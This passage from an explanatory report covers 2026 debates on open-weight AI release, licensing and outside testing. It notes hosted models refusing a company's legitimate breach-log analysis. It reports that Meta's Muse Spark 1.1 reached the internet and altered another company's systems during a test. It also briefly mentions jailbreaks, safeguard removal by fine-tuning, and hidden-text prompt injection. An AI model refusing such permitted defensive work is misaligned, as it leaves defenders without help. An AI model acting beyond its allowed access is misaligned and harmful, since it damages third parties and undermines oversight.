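Some later accounts gave GLM-5.2 a larger role. Nvidia wrote that Hugging Face had used it to contain the intrusion, and *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* (Sherman, 2026) says it helped detect the breach. Hugging Face credits GLM-5.2 only with the log analysis, which came after the company's AI-assisted monitoring had flagged the intrusion. Hugging Face does not say which model the monitoring used.

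The incident shows that safeguards on hosted models can obstruct legitimate defensive work in an emergency, and that an open-weight model can do the work instead. Rob T. Lee of the security training organisation SANS, who co-wrote a post-mortem for security chiefs, advises companies to test such a model before they need one. He does not think a procedure for requesting exceptions from a hosted model's provider is an adequate backup.

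One incident cannot show how often this happens, or whether defenders always need the weights. OpenAI has since added Hugging Face to its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, which lets the company use OpenAI's models for its defences. If Hugging Face had been in such a programme in early July, a hosted model might have analysed the log just as well, though the data would have left the company's systems. Hugging Face says that its experience is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

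Sherman uses the case to argue against banning Chinese models, saying that a ban would have left Hugging Face with only the American models that refused to help. But Hugging Face would also have had American open-weight models such as gpt-oss, and nobody has reported whether one of those could have done the job. More broadly, Sherman asks for more evidence about how useful different models are to working security teams, and a single incident provides little of it.

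The incident also provides little evidence about outside testing, because Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 as a tool and did not red-team it. It supports the claim that defenders benefit from open weights, but it does not show that scrutiny makes a model safer. A model that accepts attack commands from an investigator will probably also accept them from an attacker.

### The comparison with open-source software

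The signatories of the July letter compare open weights to open-source software, which they say showed that transparency can be more secure than secrecy. The Linux Foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026) also begins with the success of open source. The comparison is reasonable up to a point. If a researcher finds a flaw in a widely used open-source program, the maintainers publish a patch, and attackers can no longer exploit the flaw on machines where users have installed it.

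Flaws are harder to find in a model than in ordinary software. Huxiu objects that nobody can read billions of parameters as a programmer reads source code, so the letter's argument that transparent systems are safer becomes an argument that testable systems are safer. That claim is weaker, because a test reveals only the problems that somebody thought to test for. Flaws are also harder to fix, because a programmer can often correct a few faulty lines of code, while a model's developer usually has to train it further and then check whether the problem is gone.

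The new version then has to reach people who already have the old one. Tse and colleagues acknowledge that a fix to an open-weight model works only if the people who build on the model choose to adopt the fix. Many will be using fine-tuned copies, which they would have to remake from the corrected weights.

Whether users install a corrected version of a model depends on who the flaw harms. Suppose a hospital uses an open-weight model to summarise letters, and a tester discovers that hidden text in a letter can make the model reveal other patients' records. The hospital has good reason to install a corrected version, just as it would with ordinary software. But suppose the tester discovers that the model is good at planning break-ins to hospital networks. That flaw harms the hospital but helps the person running the model, who will keep the old copy. The comparison with ordinary software therefore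 fails for the kind of problem that worries governments most.

Supporters reply that in the second case the target should be patched. If outsiders learn that a model can exploit a weakness in hospital software, the software's maintainers can fix the weakness, and every copy of the model becomes less dangerous to hospitals that install the fix. Z.ai made this case in August 2026 when it announced GLM-5.3. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, the company called for an "open shield" and reported that its models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, some in the Linux kernel. It also offered to scan open-source projects for bugs. Nvidia adds that determined attackers will look for powerful AI whether or not a particular developer releases its weights.

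This reply is a good one for software, where maintainers can write a fix quickly and send it to millions of machines. It still depends on defenders moving faster than attackers, and a hospital may run old equipment that nobody updates. The reply is much weaker for biological weapons. Tse and colleagues suggest making DNA suppliers check orders for dangerous sequences, but this would need new rules and the cooperation of many companies.

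Outside testing could help defenders more if it happened before release, since attackers can download public weights as soon as everyone else can. For models with serious but tolerable risks, Tse and colleagues recommend the kind of staged release that Z.ai used for GLM-5.3. Z.ai's security partners could look for dangers while the company could still change the model or withhold it. But they needed Z.ai's permission, and Z.ai could have given them the same access without ever releasing the weights.

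## The case that outside testing does not make release safe

Most outside testers get an open-weight model on the same day as everyone else. If they find a dangerous capability, people who would misuse the model may already have copies that the developer cannot take back. Critics of open release can therefore accept that outside testers find real problems and still doubt that testing makes release safe.

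Hardly anyone argues for keeping all weights closed. *Open Questions On Open Weights*, an August 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, says nobody has admitted to leading the opposition. Most people who make the argument about timing want something milder than a ban, such as compulsory tests before release or a head start for defenders.

### One week before release and one week after

Suppose a developer plans to publish a model's weights on 15 June. An outside tester finds that the model, with its refusals suppressed, can break into a common brand of hospital records software. The developer's options depend on whether the tester's report arrives on 8 June or 22 June.

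| Response | Report arrives a week before release | Report arrives a week after release |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold the model | The developer can delay or cancel the release | The developer can take down its download page, but existing copies still work |
| Retrain the model | Every user gets the corrected version | Users get the corrected version only if they choose to install it |
| Filter requests | The developer can offer hosted access only, behind its own filters | The filters cover the developer's own service and any other host that agrees to use them |
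| Restrict access | Vetted researchers and defenders can have the weights first | Anyone may already have the weights |
| Warn the software's maintainers | They can start on a fix before attackers have the model | They start on a fix a week after attackers can get the model |

An early report does much less good if the developer sticks to its schedule. Say the model is due for release on 15 June, and the maintainers need six weeks to write a fix and get it into hospitals. If they hear about the flaw on 22 June, attackers have seven weeks, until 3 August, to use the model against unpatched hospitals. If they hear on 8 June and the release goes ahead on time, attackers still have five weeks. To close the gap, the developer would have to delay the release until 20 July while its rivals kept launching models.

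A model can spread widely within a week, as GLM-5.3's early downloads show. Many of those downloads were probably repeats or automated, but someone needs only one surviving copy to share the weights again.

A developer that learns of a danger after releasing a very large model still has some influence. Casper and colleagues point out that a model becomes much less accessible when hosts stop serving it, even though existing copies still work. Few criminals own the hardware to run Kimi K3. If the main hosts dropped it, most would have to rent data-centre machines and set the model up themselves. Dropping a model that can run on a laptop would achieve much less.

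One company controls every copy of a hosted model, so it can revoke access. The US order against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 followed a reported jailbreak, and both models were offline for more than two weeks, according to *White House to host meeting on new AI review regime* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that developers of open-weight models give up the power to revoke access and update safeguards. But revoking access can give competitors a selling point. Z.ai launched GLM-5.2 the day after the two models went offline and, according to The Next Web, cited the shutdown as evidence that American models were unreliable.

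After a release, a tester's report can also help attackers by showing them which model to use and for what. The tester can limit this by privately warning the developer and the software's maintainers. But attackers who have the weights can run the same test themselves, so secrecy may not protect hospitals for long. A late test can still reduce harm by warning defenders who would not have thought to look, but it comes too late for the developer to decide against release.

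### A head start for defenders

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, argues in *The Once And Future Fable #5* that cybersecurity defenders need a better model than attackers, and need it earlier. If both sides start together, attackers can do a lot of damage before defenders finish patching. An open release can at most give both sides the same model at the same time. Mowshowitz also expects attackers to become more numerous. Most people with hacking skills do not want to be criminals, but if AI replaces much of the skill, a criminal group can grow as fast as its funding allows.

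OpenAI has tried to give defenders this head start. Earlier in 2026 it began releasing its models' hacking capabilities only to defenders it trusted. Its president, Greg Brockman, warned on 17 August that the advantage was running out. In *The Defender's Window*, Brockman wrote that companies had since released open-weight models with hacking skills only a few months behind the best closed ones. The next, due at the end of August, seemed "likely to significantly accelerate the threat landscape". The post linked to the launch page of GLM-5.3. (In tests by UK AISI, its predecessor GLM-5.2 had performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier.)

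The head start lasts only until an open-weight model catches up, and testing that model after its release does not give defenders more time. In the post, Brockman urges companies to use this time to give AI agents to their security teams, scan their own systems immediately and clear their backlog of known flaws. Brockman did not ask for limits on open releases. When Brockman asked one of OpenAI's models to check a simple personal website, it found 13 issues in about 15 minutes and fixed them within an hour. Brockman expects that AI may favour defenders in the long run. OpenAI sells the tools recommended in the post, though Brockman notes that competitors make them too.

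The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models' cyber skills* called the passage about open weights a specific, dated prediction, so it can be tested against events. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models in the newsletter Interconnects, at first thought such warnings were not coming true. More than a month after GLM-5.3's weights came out, he saw little public evidence of change. The newsletter even suggested that if Anthropic's Mythos had leaked as an open-weight model in April, the world would have been "more or less fine".

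A wave of disclosures of critical security flaws followed, which people in the industry called "Black October". One of the flaws was in GitLab, a platform that software teams use to store and manage code. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by the earlier view but admitted being nervous about it and having doubts about the word "fine".

October's surge in disclosures may mean that defenders are finding flaws faster, since a software's maintainers can usually start fixing a flaw once someone discloses it. Lambert takes reports of overstretched security teams as a sign that the system is working. The number of disclosures also does not show which models helped find the flaws, so it cannot be used to determine how much GLM-5.3 contributed.

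### Anthropic's conditions and Techdirt's reply

Amodei set out Anthropic's position on open-weight models on 27 July 2026, a week after the US Treasury Secretary raised the prospect of sanctions on Chinese developers of such models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026). Amodei wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing about misuse, because the people likely to misuse them are not legitimate American businesses.

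Amodei worries most that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for military dominance or repression, whether or not anyone publishes the weights. A lesser worry is that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models themselves will have harmful aims. Open weights may add to this risk because safeguards and monitoring are hard to apply to them and released weights "cannot be withdrawn".

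Anthropic wants the United States to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China and to crack down on industrial-scale distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another developer's model. It also wants all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, to undergo safety testing before release, covering hacking, biology and alignment. Amodei welcomed industry proposals that would exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities. China would have to take part for the tests to work, and Amodei thinks it might, since biological weapons threaten it too.

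Amodei disagreed with the safety claims in the July industry letter. He argued that open weights do not necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, and that broad access may well help attackers more than defenders. His main example was biology. A capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while defence would take years even at the pace of Operation Warp Speed, the US programme that hurried Covid-19 vaccines into use. A head start of a few months may give defenders time to patch a lot of software, but they would need longer to protect a population against a new virus.

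Masnick (2026) replied in the Techdirt article *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* that Anthropic was opposing a ban while asking the government to remove what makes good open-weight models possible. Masnick argued that pre-release testing would catch a dangerous ability however the model had acquired it, so a crackdown on distillation would only hurt cheaper competitors without improving safety. The article also warned that compulsory testing can turn into expensive paperwork that only the largest companies can afford. According to Axios, David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, has similarly complained of "regulatory capture", in which rules written for safety could entrench the biggest firms.

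Masnick's objection is strong on distillation. Amodei wrote that distillation lets China build much better models than its chips would otherwise allow, so stopping it would presumably leave the public with weaker open-weight models. But Amodei wanted the crackdown mainly because he feared that a hostile state would overtake the United States. Safety testing would not address that, because a government that secretly trained a model for its army would not submit it for testing.

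The objection is weaker when applied to testing, because anyone could still download, inspect and fine-tune a model that passed. A company that can afford to train a model near the frontier can probably afford to have it tested, but the cost could be a barrier for the many people who fine-tune such models and publish the results. Amodei did not say whether they would need a new test each time. The statement also does not define "sufficiently capable" or explain what would happen to a model that failed.

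### Releasing models in tiers

In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) of the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, propose that after a test, developers should open a model only as far as they can show that doing so is safe.

Government bodies such as UK AISI would set risk thresholds and document how to test for them. Specialists in fields such as biology, chemical weapons and critical infrastructure would help write the threat scenarios, and security agencies could contribute classified information. Developers would assess each model against these standards before release. The assessment could take the form of a "safety case", a structured argument that makes precise claims about a system's safety and gives the evidence for them.

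The result would decide how widely the developer shared the model:

- Most models would stay below the thresholds, and anyone could download them.
- If a model exceeded a threshold but had clear scientific value, only vetted researchers could download it. Biomedical databases such as UK Biobank already restrict access in this way.
- Other researchers could use such a model in a sandbox, a controlled environment that does not give them the raw weights.
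- Some future models might be too dangerous for any of these arrangements, and most of the world would never have access to them.

The proposal gives no number for any threshold. It also depends on vetted users keeping the weights secure. If 500 researchers had copies and each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking theirs in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year would be about 39%. A sandbox avoids this risk, but it may not let testers retrain the model or look inside it, which are the main reasons for giving them the weights.

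The same researchers discuss a real case in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, an essay in Transformer. In July 2025 OpenAI delayed gpt-oss for more safety testing. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes how the company trained a version to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, then compared it with other models. OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss was not substantially more dangerous than the models already available, and released it. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability without publishing comparable tests.

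Özcan and colleagues object that OpenAI was measuring against a shifting baseline, with no outside oversight. Each release raises the level of danger that the next developer can treat as normal. If eight models in a row are each 10% more dangerous than the last, no single increase looks large, but the danger more than doubles. A fixed threshold would stop this drift if rival developers accepted it too.

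Thinking Machines Lab, an American developer of open-weight models, uses a more flexible standard. In *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), the company considers both whether a model is safe and whether the world around it is ready. It says it will choose the most open option the evidence supports, with staged releases while defences improve. A model too dangerous to release in March might therefore be acceptable in November if hospitals had patched their software by then. However, the developer still makes the judgement, and it has a commercial interest in the answer.

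### What developers cannot yet prevent or measure

Both compulsory testing and tiered release rely on testers' ability to predict how dangerous a model will be after strangers modify it. Casper and 21 co-authors, including researchers at UK AISI, Hugging Face and FAR.AI, list 16 unsolved technical problems relevant to such predictions. The problems cover every stage from a model's training data to its spread after release.

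One approach is to leave dangerous material out of the training data. This has worked well in some biology experiments, but one attempt to apply it to gpt-oss was ineffective. It is harder to do for hacking, because defenders need much of the same knowledge as attackers. A model may also be able to look up what it never learned. Another approach is to train models so that their safeguards survive later changes. The inventors of these methods often report impressive resistance, but other teams usually defeat them much sooner than those results suggest. This is a good argument for outside testing, but it also means that developers cannot yet rely on these safeguards when they publish weights.

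Most developers of leading open-weight models do not report how their models behave after deliberate tampering. Casper and colleagues knew of only one model, gpt-oss, with published results from hostile fine-tuning before release. Researchers have not agreed which modifications a worst-case test should include, and a safeguard that survives one kind may fail against another. A model could therefore pass a pre-release test done in good faith and turn out to be dangerous. A failed test would still give a developer good reason to delay release.

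A released model is hard to trace because people alter models, combine them and publish them under new names, and it is still difficult to make identifying marks that are both reliable and hard to remove. Partial release has technical problems too. A developer could keep part of a model on its own servers, but nobody knows how easily outsiders could reconstruct the missing part, and the constant communication with those servers slows the model down. Casper and colleagues do not conclude that developers should stop releasing weights, and they call for more openness about research methods and evaluations as well.

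### The gap in the US review

The US government set up a voluntary review of powerful AI models in 2026 but apparently excluded open-weight ones. An executive order of 2 June allows companies to give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before release. On 4 August the White House showed leading AI companies how the review would work. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) and *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reported the exemption the next day. According to Xinhua, which cited people familiar with the plan, the review covers only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking skills.

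Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, considers the exemption a mistake because open-weight models pose foreseeable risks, just as closed ones do. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) uses Meta as an example. During a security test, Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet and altered another company's systems. Meta disclosed this on 5 August, almost four weeks after releasing the model to customers. It planned to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2, which would apparently exempt that version from the review even though Meta could never recall the weights.

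Critics commonly object that reviewing an open-weight model is pointless because users can remove its safeguards. MacCarthy answers that people can defeat the safeguards of closed models too. A better answer is that a capability evaluation does not depend on safeguards, and the government could use the result to advise a developer not to publish.

MacCarthy wants Congress to make the review compulsory and to ban models that fail. Critics say that a ban would be useless once the weights were public, since only law-abiding Americans would obey it. MacCarthy replies that applying the law to Hugging Face and the large cloud companies would push a banned model underground, and that cooperation with China could deal with hosts abroad. This reply is more convincing for a model that needs a data centre than for one that runs on a laptop. A model is also much easier to block before its first download.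 MacCarthy adds that the United States would have more leverage in safety talks with China if it required every model, open or closed, to meet American safety rules before entering the US market.

The exemption has a drawback as well as an advantage for open-weight developers. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that the White House had largely left open-source developers out of the preview, so mostly the big companies know the rules. A coalition of groups from the left and right has asked the government to publish the rules.

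It is unclear whether open-weight models are still exempt in December 2026. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the government had not published the framework it completed in August, so outsiders could not check its terms. Xinhua's sources expected that an exempt model could face review later if its abilities increased sharply, so the exemption may not be permanent.

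## Should licences treat the largest firms differently?

Supporters of size clauses make three arguments. The first is that developers need to recover their training costs, and hosts that sell access to their models can afford to contribute. The second is that the few giants a clause excludes do not need free help from a competitor. The third is that a host with a huge number of customers should pass a security check before it offers them a powerful model. Critics reply that size clauses break the basic promise of open source, and that vague terms burden companies nobody meant to exclude. Developers have said little in public about why they write these clauses, so commentators have had to infer most of the motives.

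### Recovering the cost of training

A company that downloads a model under the MIT License can sell access to it and pay the developer nothing. Suppose a developer spends $100 million on training a model and earns $20 million, after running costs, from its own API in the first year. A large cloud company sells $200 million of access to the same model and spends $140 million on chips, power and staff. The table shows the results of three arrangements, in millions of dollars.

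| | No clause | Host pays 15% of sales | Host pays 30% of sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host's sales | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Host's running costs | 140 | 140 | 140 |
| Payment to the developer | 0 | 30 | 60 |
| Left for the host | 60 | 30 | 0 |
| Developer's income, including its own API | 20 | 50 | 80 |
| Training cost still to recover | 80 | 50 | 20 |

Without a clause, the host makes three times as much from the model as the developer that paid to train it. A 15% share gives the developer a much better chance of affording its next model. At 30%, the host has nothing left, so it would have to raise its prices or drop the model. If it dropped the model and its customers switched to a competing one, the developer would be back to $20 million. So a clause helps the developer only if it leaves hosts enough profit to make hosting worthwhile.

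Commentators think Moonshot added the Kimi K3 clause to recover its costs. The blog Interconnected (not Lambert's Interconnects) calls the clause an understandable attempt to earn money from an expensive model before the company goes public. Dina (2026) reports in *China's open AI models may start charging, Goldman says* that Goldman Sachs has suggested other Chinese developers may also start charging cloud platforms to host their models, a change the bank calls "paid weights".

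Unnamed sources told Reuters in August that Moonshot wanted up to 30% of the revenue from K3 services on Microsoft's, Amazon's and Google's clouds. Global Times' *US cloud giants in talks to host China's Kimi K3* (2026) noted that the talks were at an early stage and might fail. *Kimi也要“入关”了？* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 字母榜, reported that Moonshot had already signed similar deals with some smaller cloud companies. It also reported that Moonshot and the big cloud companies still had to settle how to count the revenue and how to audit the amount of text K3 processed.

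The cost-recovery argument is strong, but a developer has other ways to raise money. Huxiu's *开源模型们不想让所有人都免费使用了* ("Open-source models no longer want everyone to use them for free", 2026) gives two examples. DeepSeek kept its V4-Pro model under the MIT License and raised its own API's peak-hour price by 350%. Z.ai raised its API prices by 83% in early 2026, and usage still grew by 400%. Demand for AI was rising quickly anyway, so Z.ai's growth does not prove that customers ignored the price. A developer also has less room to raise prices if other hosts can sell the same model more cheaply.

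Open release brings a developer some benefits even when hosts pay nothing. Moonshot's first Kimi model was closed and attracted so little interest that the company decided to publish the weights of later ones, according to Interconnected. Those models made Moonshot known in the United States. The company also needs other hosts, since it had to pause new sign-ups in the rush after K3's launch. Some customers would not send their data to a Chinese company, so Moonshot can earn money from them only through a host they trust.

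K3's clause uses the revenue of the whole corporate group to decide who has to negotiate, though a clause designed for cost recovery would ideally depend on what a host earns from the model. Huxiu compares a start-up that makes $19 million a year, all from selling API access to models, with a cloud company that makes $10 billion and has only just begun to offer K3. Only the cloud company needs an agreement. Total revenue is therefore a poor measure of who is profiting from Moonshot's work, although it is easier to check than revenue from one model, and the agreement itself can still set a fee based on K3 sales.

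The clause may also make it easier for the US government to keep K3 out of American data centres. Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official, has argued that courts might treat downloading weights as a transfer of information, which the government has less power to restrict than a commercial service. A contract with Moonshot would clearly be a business transaction, as Interconnected points out, and sanctions or Commerce Department rules could block it. On 22 July, five days before the weights came out, the US Treasury Secretary said the government was considering putting Moonshot on a trade blacklist.

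### Denying free help to competitors

A consumer platform with a billion users can add a free chatbot to its app and reach more people in a week than a small developer could in years. If the chatbot runs on the small developer's model, the developer has paid to build something that strengthens a competitor. Supporters of licence terms that restrict the largest firms argue that those firms can train their own model, buy one or negotiate a separate licence, while everyone else gets the weights for free.

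Analysts saw this motive in Meta's 700-million-user clause. Rajesh Kandaswamy of the research firm Gartner told Robison in 2023 that the clause seemed designed to stop large competitors from benefiting from Meta's work. Meta declined to comment. The Llama 2 licence also prohibited using the model to improve other large language models, which fits this interpretation. Andrew Cornwall of Forrester, another research firm, thought the clause would encourage cooperation from partners "too big to sue or buy". On that view, Meta wanted large companies to negotiate and might have been glad to license Llama to them.

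The competition argument is much less convincing for Meta than for a small developer. Meta itself had far more than 700 million users, so the clause protected one giant company from a few others. When Llama 2 came out, Meta's Nick Clegg was publicly arguing against leaving foundational technology in the hands of a few corporate giants. Withholding help from other giants might be consistent with that aim, but it also protects Meta's own position.

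The clause also may not have hurt the companies it excluded very much. Snap, which passed the threshold, had already built its My AI chatbot on OpenAI's technology. A company like that can buy another model if Meta refuses it a licence. The clause might still have raised such a company's costs, especially if it wanted to run a model on its own machines.

Alibaba's clause on "AI work assistants" looks like another attempt to limit competition, because Alibaba sells such assistants. That is an inference from the wording, and the revenue threshold suggests that Alibaba may also want licence fees. Devstral 2's clause is harder to defend on competition grounds, because it also excludes companies that will never compete with Mistral. It makes more sense as a way to charge companies that can afford to pay.

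### Checking the largest hosts first

The security argument applies best to GLM-5.3, since Z.ai requires a security review and does not ask for a fee. Z.ai writes in the model card that the model's hacking ability "developed faster than we expected", but does not explain the licence clause there. Safety is a plausible motive, because the clause uses the word "security" and Z.ai had earlier delayed the release of the weights. Z.ai may also want some influence over the cloud companies that sell its model.

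A big host could make a dangerous model available to millions of people within days. It also controls system-level safeguards that are not included when someone downloads the model. Suppose a cloud company offers GLM-5.3 through free trial accounts and does not check who opens them. A criminal could open 500 accounts under false names and use the model to look for flaws in hospital software. A review before launch could require the company to verify its customers and monitor them for suspicious activity. The company would probably comply, because it has a reputation to protect and a legal department.

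Revenue is a poor guide to danger. Suppose one host has $12 billion in revenue, mostly from office software, and offers GLM-5.3 to 2,000 customers whose identities it has checked. Suppose another has $50 million in revenue and offers the model to 200,000 anonymous customers. Z.ai's clause requires a review only for the first. It would be better to base the threshold on the number of people who can use the model through a host, perhaps with stricter rules for hosts that do not know who their customers are.

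Z.ai could reply that it has too few staff to review every host at once, and that the largest companies could quickly become the largest hosts of GLM-5.3. That would justify reviewing them early, but not leaving every smaller host permanently unchecked. An independent auditor working to published criteria could provide the same protection without letting Z.ai judge its own competitors.

MiniMax has explained a different kind of restriction more fully. The licence for its video model H3 excluded users in the EU, the UK, South Korea and the United States unless they obtained separate permission. On a discussion page for users, *Any License Question Ask here!*, the company wrote that it could enforce safeguards on its own servers but would find this much harder once people had the weights. It therefore offered to license organisations in those places that committed to suitable controls. Safety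 was only part of its reasoning, because MiniMax was also worried about new regulations and was fighting a copyright case against Hollywood studios.

One user asked how MiniMax would verify that licensees were not misusing the model, and predicted that "only companies will comply". Z.ai's review has the same limit. It cannot stop a criminal who runs GLM-5.3 on rented machines, and can reduce harm only from people who would use the model through a large, law-abiding host.

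### What the Open Source Definition requires

The Open Source Definition is a list of ten criteria that a software licence must meet before the Open Source Initiative (OSI) will call it open source. Three of them conflict with size clauses, and OSI's *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* (2006) explains the reason for each:

- Criterion 5 prohibits discrimination against any person or group. OSI's reason is that a project benefits most when the widest range of people can contribute.
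- Criterion 6 prohibits restrictions on any field of use, including business. OSI wants commercial users to join the community.
- Criterion 7 says that everyone who receives the program must have the same rights without needing an additional licence. OSI wants to stop developers from closing up software indirectly, for example by requiring a non-disclosure agreement.

OSI applied criteria 5 and 6 to Llama 2 in *Meta's LLaMa license is not Open Source*. It objected to the limits on commercial use for some companies and to the acceptable-use policy, which barred everyone from using the model for certain purposes. OSI said that limiting competitors' use of the model took the licence "out of the category" of open source, though it did not question Meta's wish to do so. A year later, OSI's *Meta's LLaMa license is still not Open Source* reached the same verdict on the Llama 3 licences, which had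 kept the old restrictions and, according to OSI, also excluded people in the European Union.

By the same reasoning, Kimi K3's clause fails criterion 5 because it depends on a company's size, and criterion 6 because it singles out hosting. Its requirement for a separate agreement conflicts with criterion 7. noze concludes that GLM-5.3's licence falls outside the definition too, because it requires Z.ai's approval for one kind of use.

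A licence that fails the definition is not open source, but whether its restriction is bad depends on the reasons behind the criteria. OSI's strongest reason is that people should be able to build on a work without asking anyone's permission. Suppose a small hosting company with $15 million in revenue spends a year building its service around K3. When its revenue passes $20 million, it has to negotiate with Moonshot, which knows that switching to another model would be expensive. The host might have to negotiate even sooner if a large cloud company bought it, because the buyer would probably count as its affiliate. With an MIT licence, the host could grow or sell itself without losing its rights.

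OSI's argument about contributions applies less directly to weights than to software, because outsiders cannot send in small corrections for the next version, and a developer may have little use for their fine-tuned copies. But large companies also employ engineers who write software that makes models run faster, and security teams who can test the models. A licence that discourages those companies may reduce that work, even if it lets them use the model internally.

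### Vague terms and the cost of legal advice

A custom licence also imposes costs on companies it was never meant to restrict. Suppose 1,000 companies consider using a model, and each pays a lawyer $5,000 to read its licence. If the size clause applies to only ten of them, the other 990 spend a total of $4.95 million to confirm that it doesn't apply to them. Most would not need this advice for an MIT or Apache licence, because their lawyers already know the terms.

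Brand and Lambert accept that developers have obvious reasons for writing such licences, but point out that companies have plenty of good alternatives, both open and closed. A company choosing between two models of similar quality may pick the one whose licence it already understands. Willison, who calls these custom terms "janky" licences, was interested in a new feature of the database Redis but expected to use it rarely because Redis had such a licence. When Redis returned to an open source licence in May 2025, Willison looked forward to trying the feature properly.

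MiniMax's licences show that users can struggle to understand terms even after the company has tried to explain them. In a discussion titled *license* on the Hugging Face page for MiniMax M2.7, a developer asked whether they needed permission to use the model to write a commercial application, one of the most common uses of a coding model. Users later welcomed the looser licence for M3, which defines commercial use, but one of them complained on M3's discussion page that the definition and its examples were still inconsistent. The user argued that a strict reading would require permission and a "Built with MiniMax M3" notice for almost everything. Others had told the same user that the restriction applied only to companies selling the model as a service.

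A reseller can make it easier to get a licence, but users still have to work out whether they need one. Comfy sells commercial licences for MiniMax's video and audio models. According to Comfy's *MiniMax commercial licensing* (2026), customers need a licence if they run the models on their own hardware for commercial work. Customers of Comfy's cloud do not, because their subscription already includes commercial rights.

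Better drafting could solve much of this. A licence could define an affiliate as a company under more than 50% common ownership, explain how to count revenue, and publish a standard price for companies above the threshold. The remaining burden would be the time it takes to read an unfamiliar licence, which developers could reduce by agreeing on one shared text, as the software industry has done with its standard licences. The objection is therefore a good argument against the current clauses, but it does not rule out size limits.

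A very good model can also attract companies despite an awkward licence. Seven providers offered K3 on the day its weights came out, even though Interconnected expected almost every cloud platform that resells models to need an agreement. Willison's 2025 warning about Llama concerned a model with close competitors, and a competitor's simpler licence matters less when its model is clearly worse.

### Whether $20 million reaches only giants

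Defenders often describe size clauses as a restriction on giant companies. In a discussion on Kimi K3's Hugging Face page, one user said it was natural for Moonshot to protect an expensive model from "mega corps". Another replied that the hardware needed to run K3 costs around $1 million, so no company with less than $20 million in revenue could afford it. Interconnected similarly called the threshold "comically low".

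The reply is exaggerated, because a company can rent hardware, and some established hosts are below the limit. SiliconFlow, which Huxiu describes as China's largest independent seller of AI model output, had revenue of about $7.7 million in 2025. It would have needed about 2.6 times that revenue to reach K3's threshold. But the threshold also applies to many hosting businesses that are tiny compared with Amazon or Google.

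Another user pointed out that the K3 licence uses revenue rather than profit, which matters because hosts spend heavily on chips. Suppose a host has $22 million in revenue and $20 million in costs, and half of its revenue comes from K3. Giving Moonshot 30% of its K3 revenue would cost the host $3.3 million, turning a $2 million profit into a $1.3 million loss. A cloud giant could cover such a loss for years with profits from its other businesses. If Moonshot demanded the same share from both, the clause would hurt the small host more than the large company it was supposedly aimed at.

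Moonshot can avoid this by offering smaller hosts a lower share, and it may already do so. A fairer licence would put the lower share in its terms, and could do so by charging only on K3 sales above a fixed amount, just as a higher rate of income tax applies only to income above a certain level. A host would then have no reason to keep its revenue just below $20 million. The competition and security arguments would support a far higher threshold, closer to GLM-5.3's $10 billion, because they concern companies with exceptional power or reach.

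### Whether "open-weight" is a fair label

K3 meets the usual definition of "open-weight" because the public can download it. One user in the K3 discussion argued that it was "not even open weights", because a large host needs Moonshot's permission, and called it a "licensable model". That description is reasonable from the host's point of view. The label "open-weight" is fair for K3 and GLM-5.3 as long as nobody takes it to mean that every use is free.

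The label is more misleading for MiniMax H3. One user complained that MiniMax had promoted the model as open-weight without making the restrictions clear before release. Developers in the United States and the European Union could download the files, but they needed separate permission under the licence to run the model. MiniMax offered them an application form that asked for the full legal name of the applicant's company, and a hobbyist asked what someone without a company should enter.

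## What outside testers have found

Since July 2026, government institutes in Britain, the United States and Japan have published tests of leading open-weight models, and so have the AI company Anthropic and the security firm Irregular. Nearly all the tests concern hacking, and most cover Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 or Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. Outside testers measured risks that a developer had left out of its own results, and they contradicted one of its claims. They also gave one model scores ranging from 3.8% to about 61% on the same hacking test, mostly because they ran it differently.

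### CAISI's copy of GLM-5.2

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and CAISI finished its assessment about three weeks later. CAISI tested the model's hacking ability, its safeguards, and how well it resists attacks on itself. Z.ai had published scores for coding and other general skills, but none for these three areas.

CAISI first checked that its copy of the model worked properly, because a badly configured model can look less capable than it is. It ran a compressed version of the weights because Z.ai seemed to use the same version for its customers. CAISI then ran two tests whose results Z.ai had published, one in graduate-level science and one in competition mathematics, and reproduced Z.ai's scores, which made a serious setup error unlikely.

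Small choices still affected the results. For the mathematics tests, CAISI gave the model a short instruction from Z.ai on how to lay out its answers. Without it, the model scored 5–10% lower.

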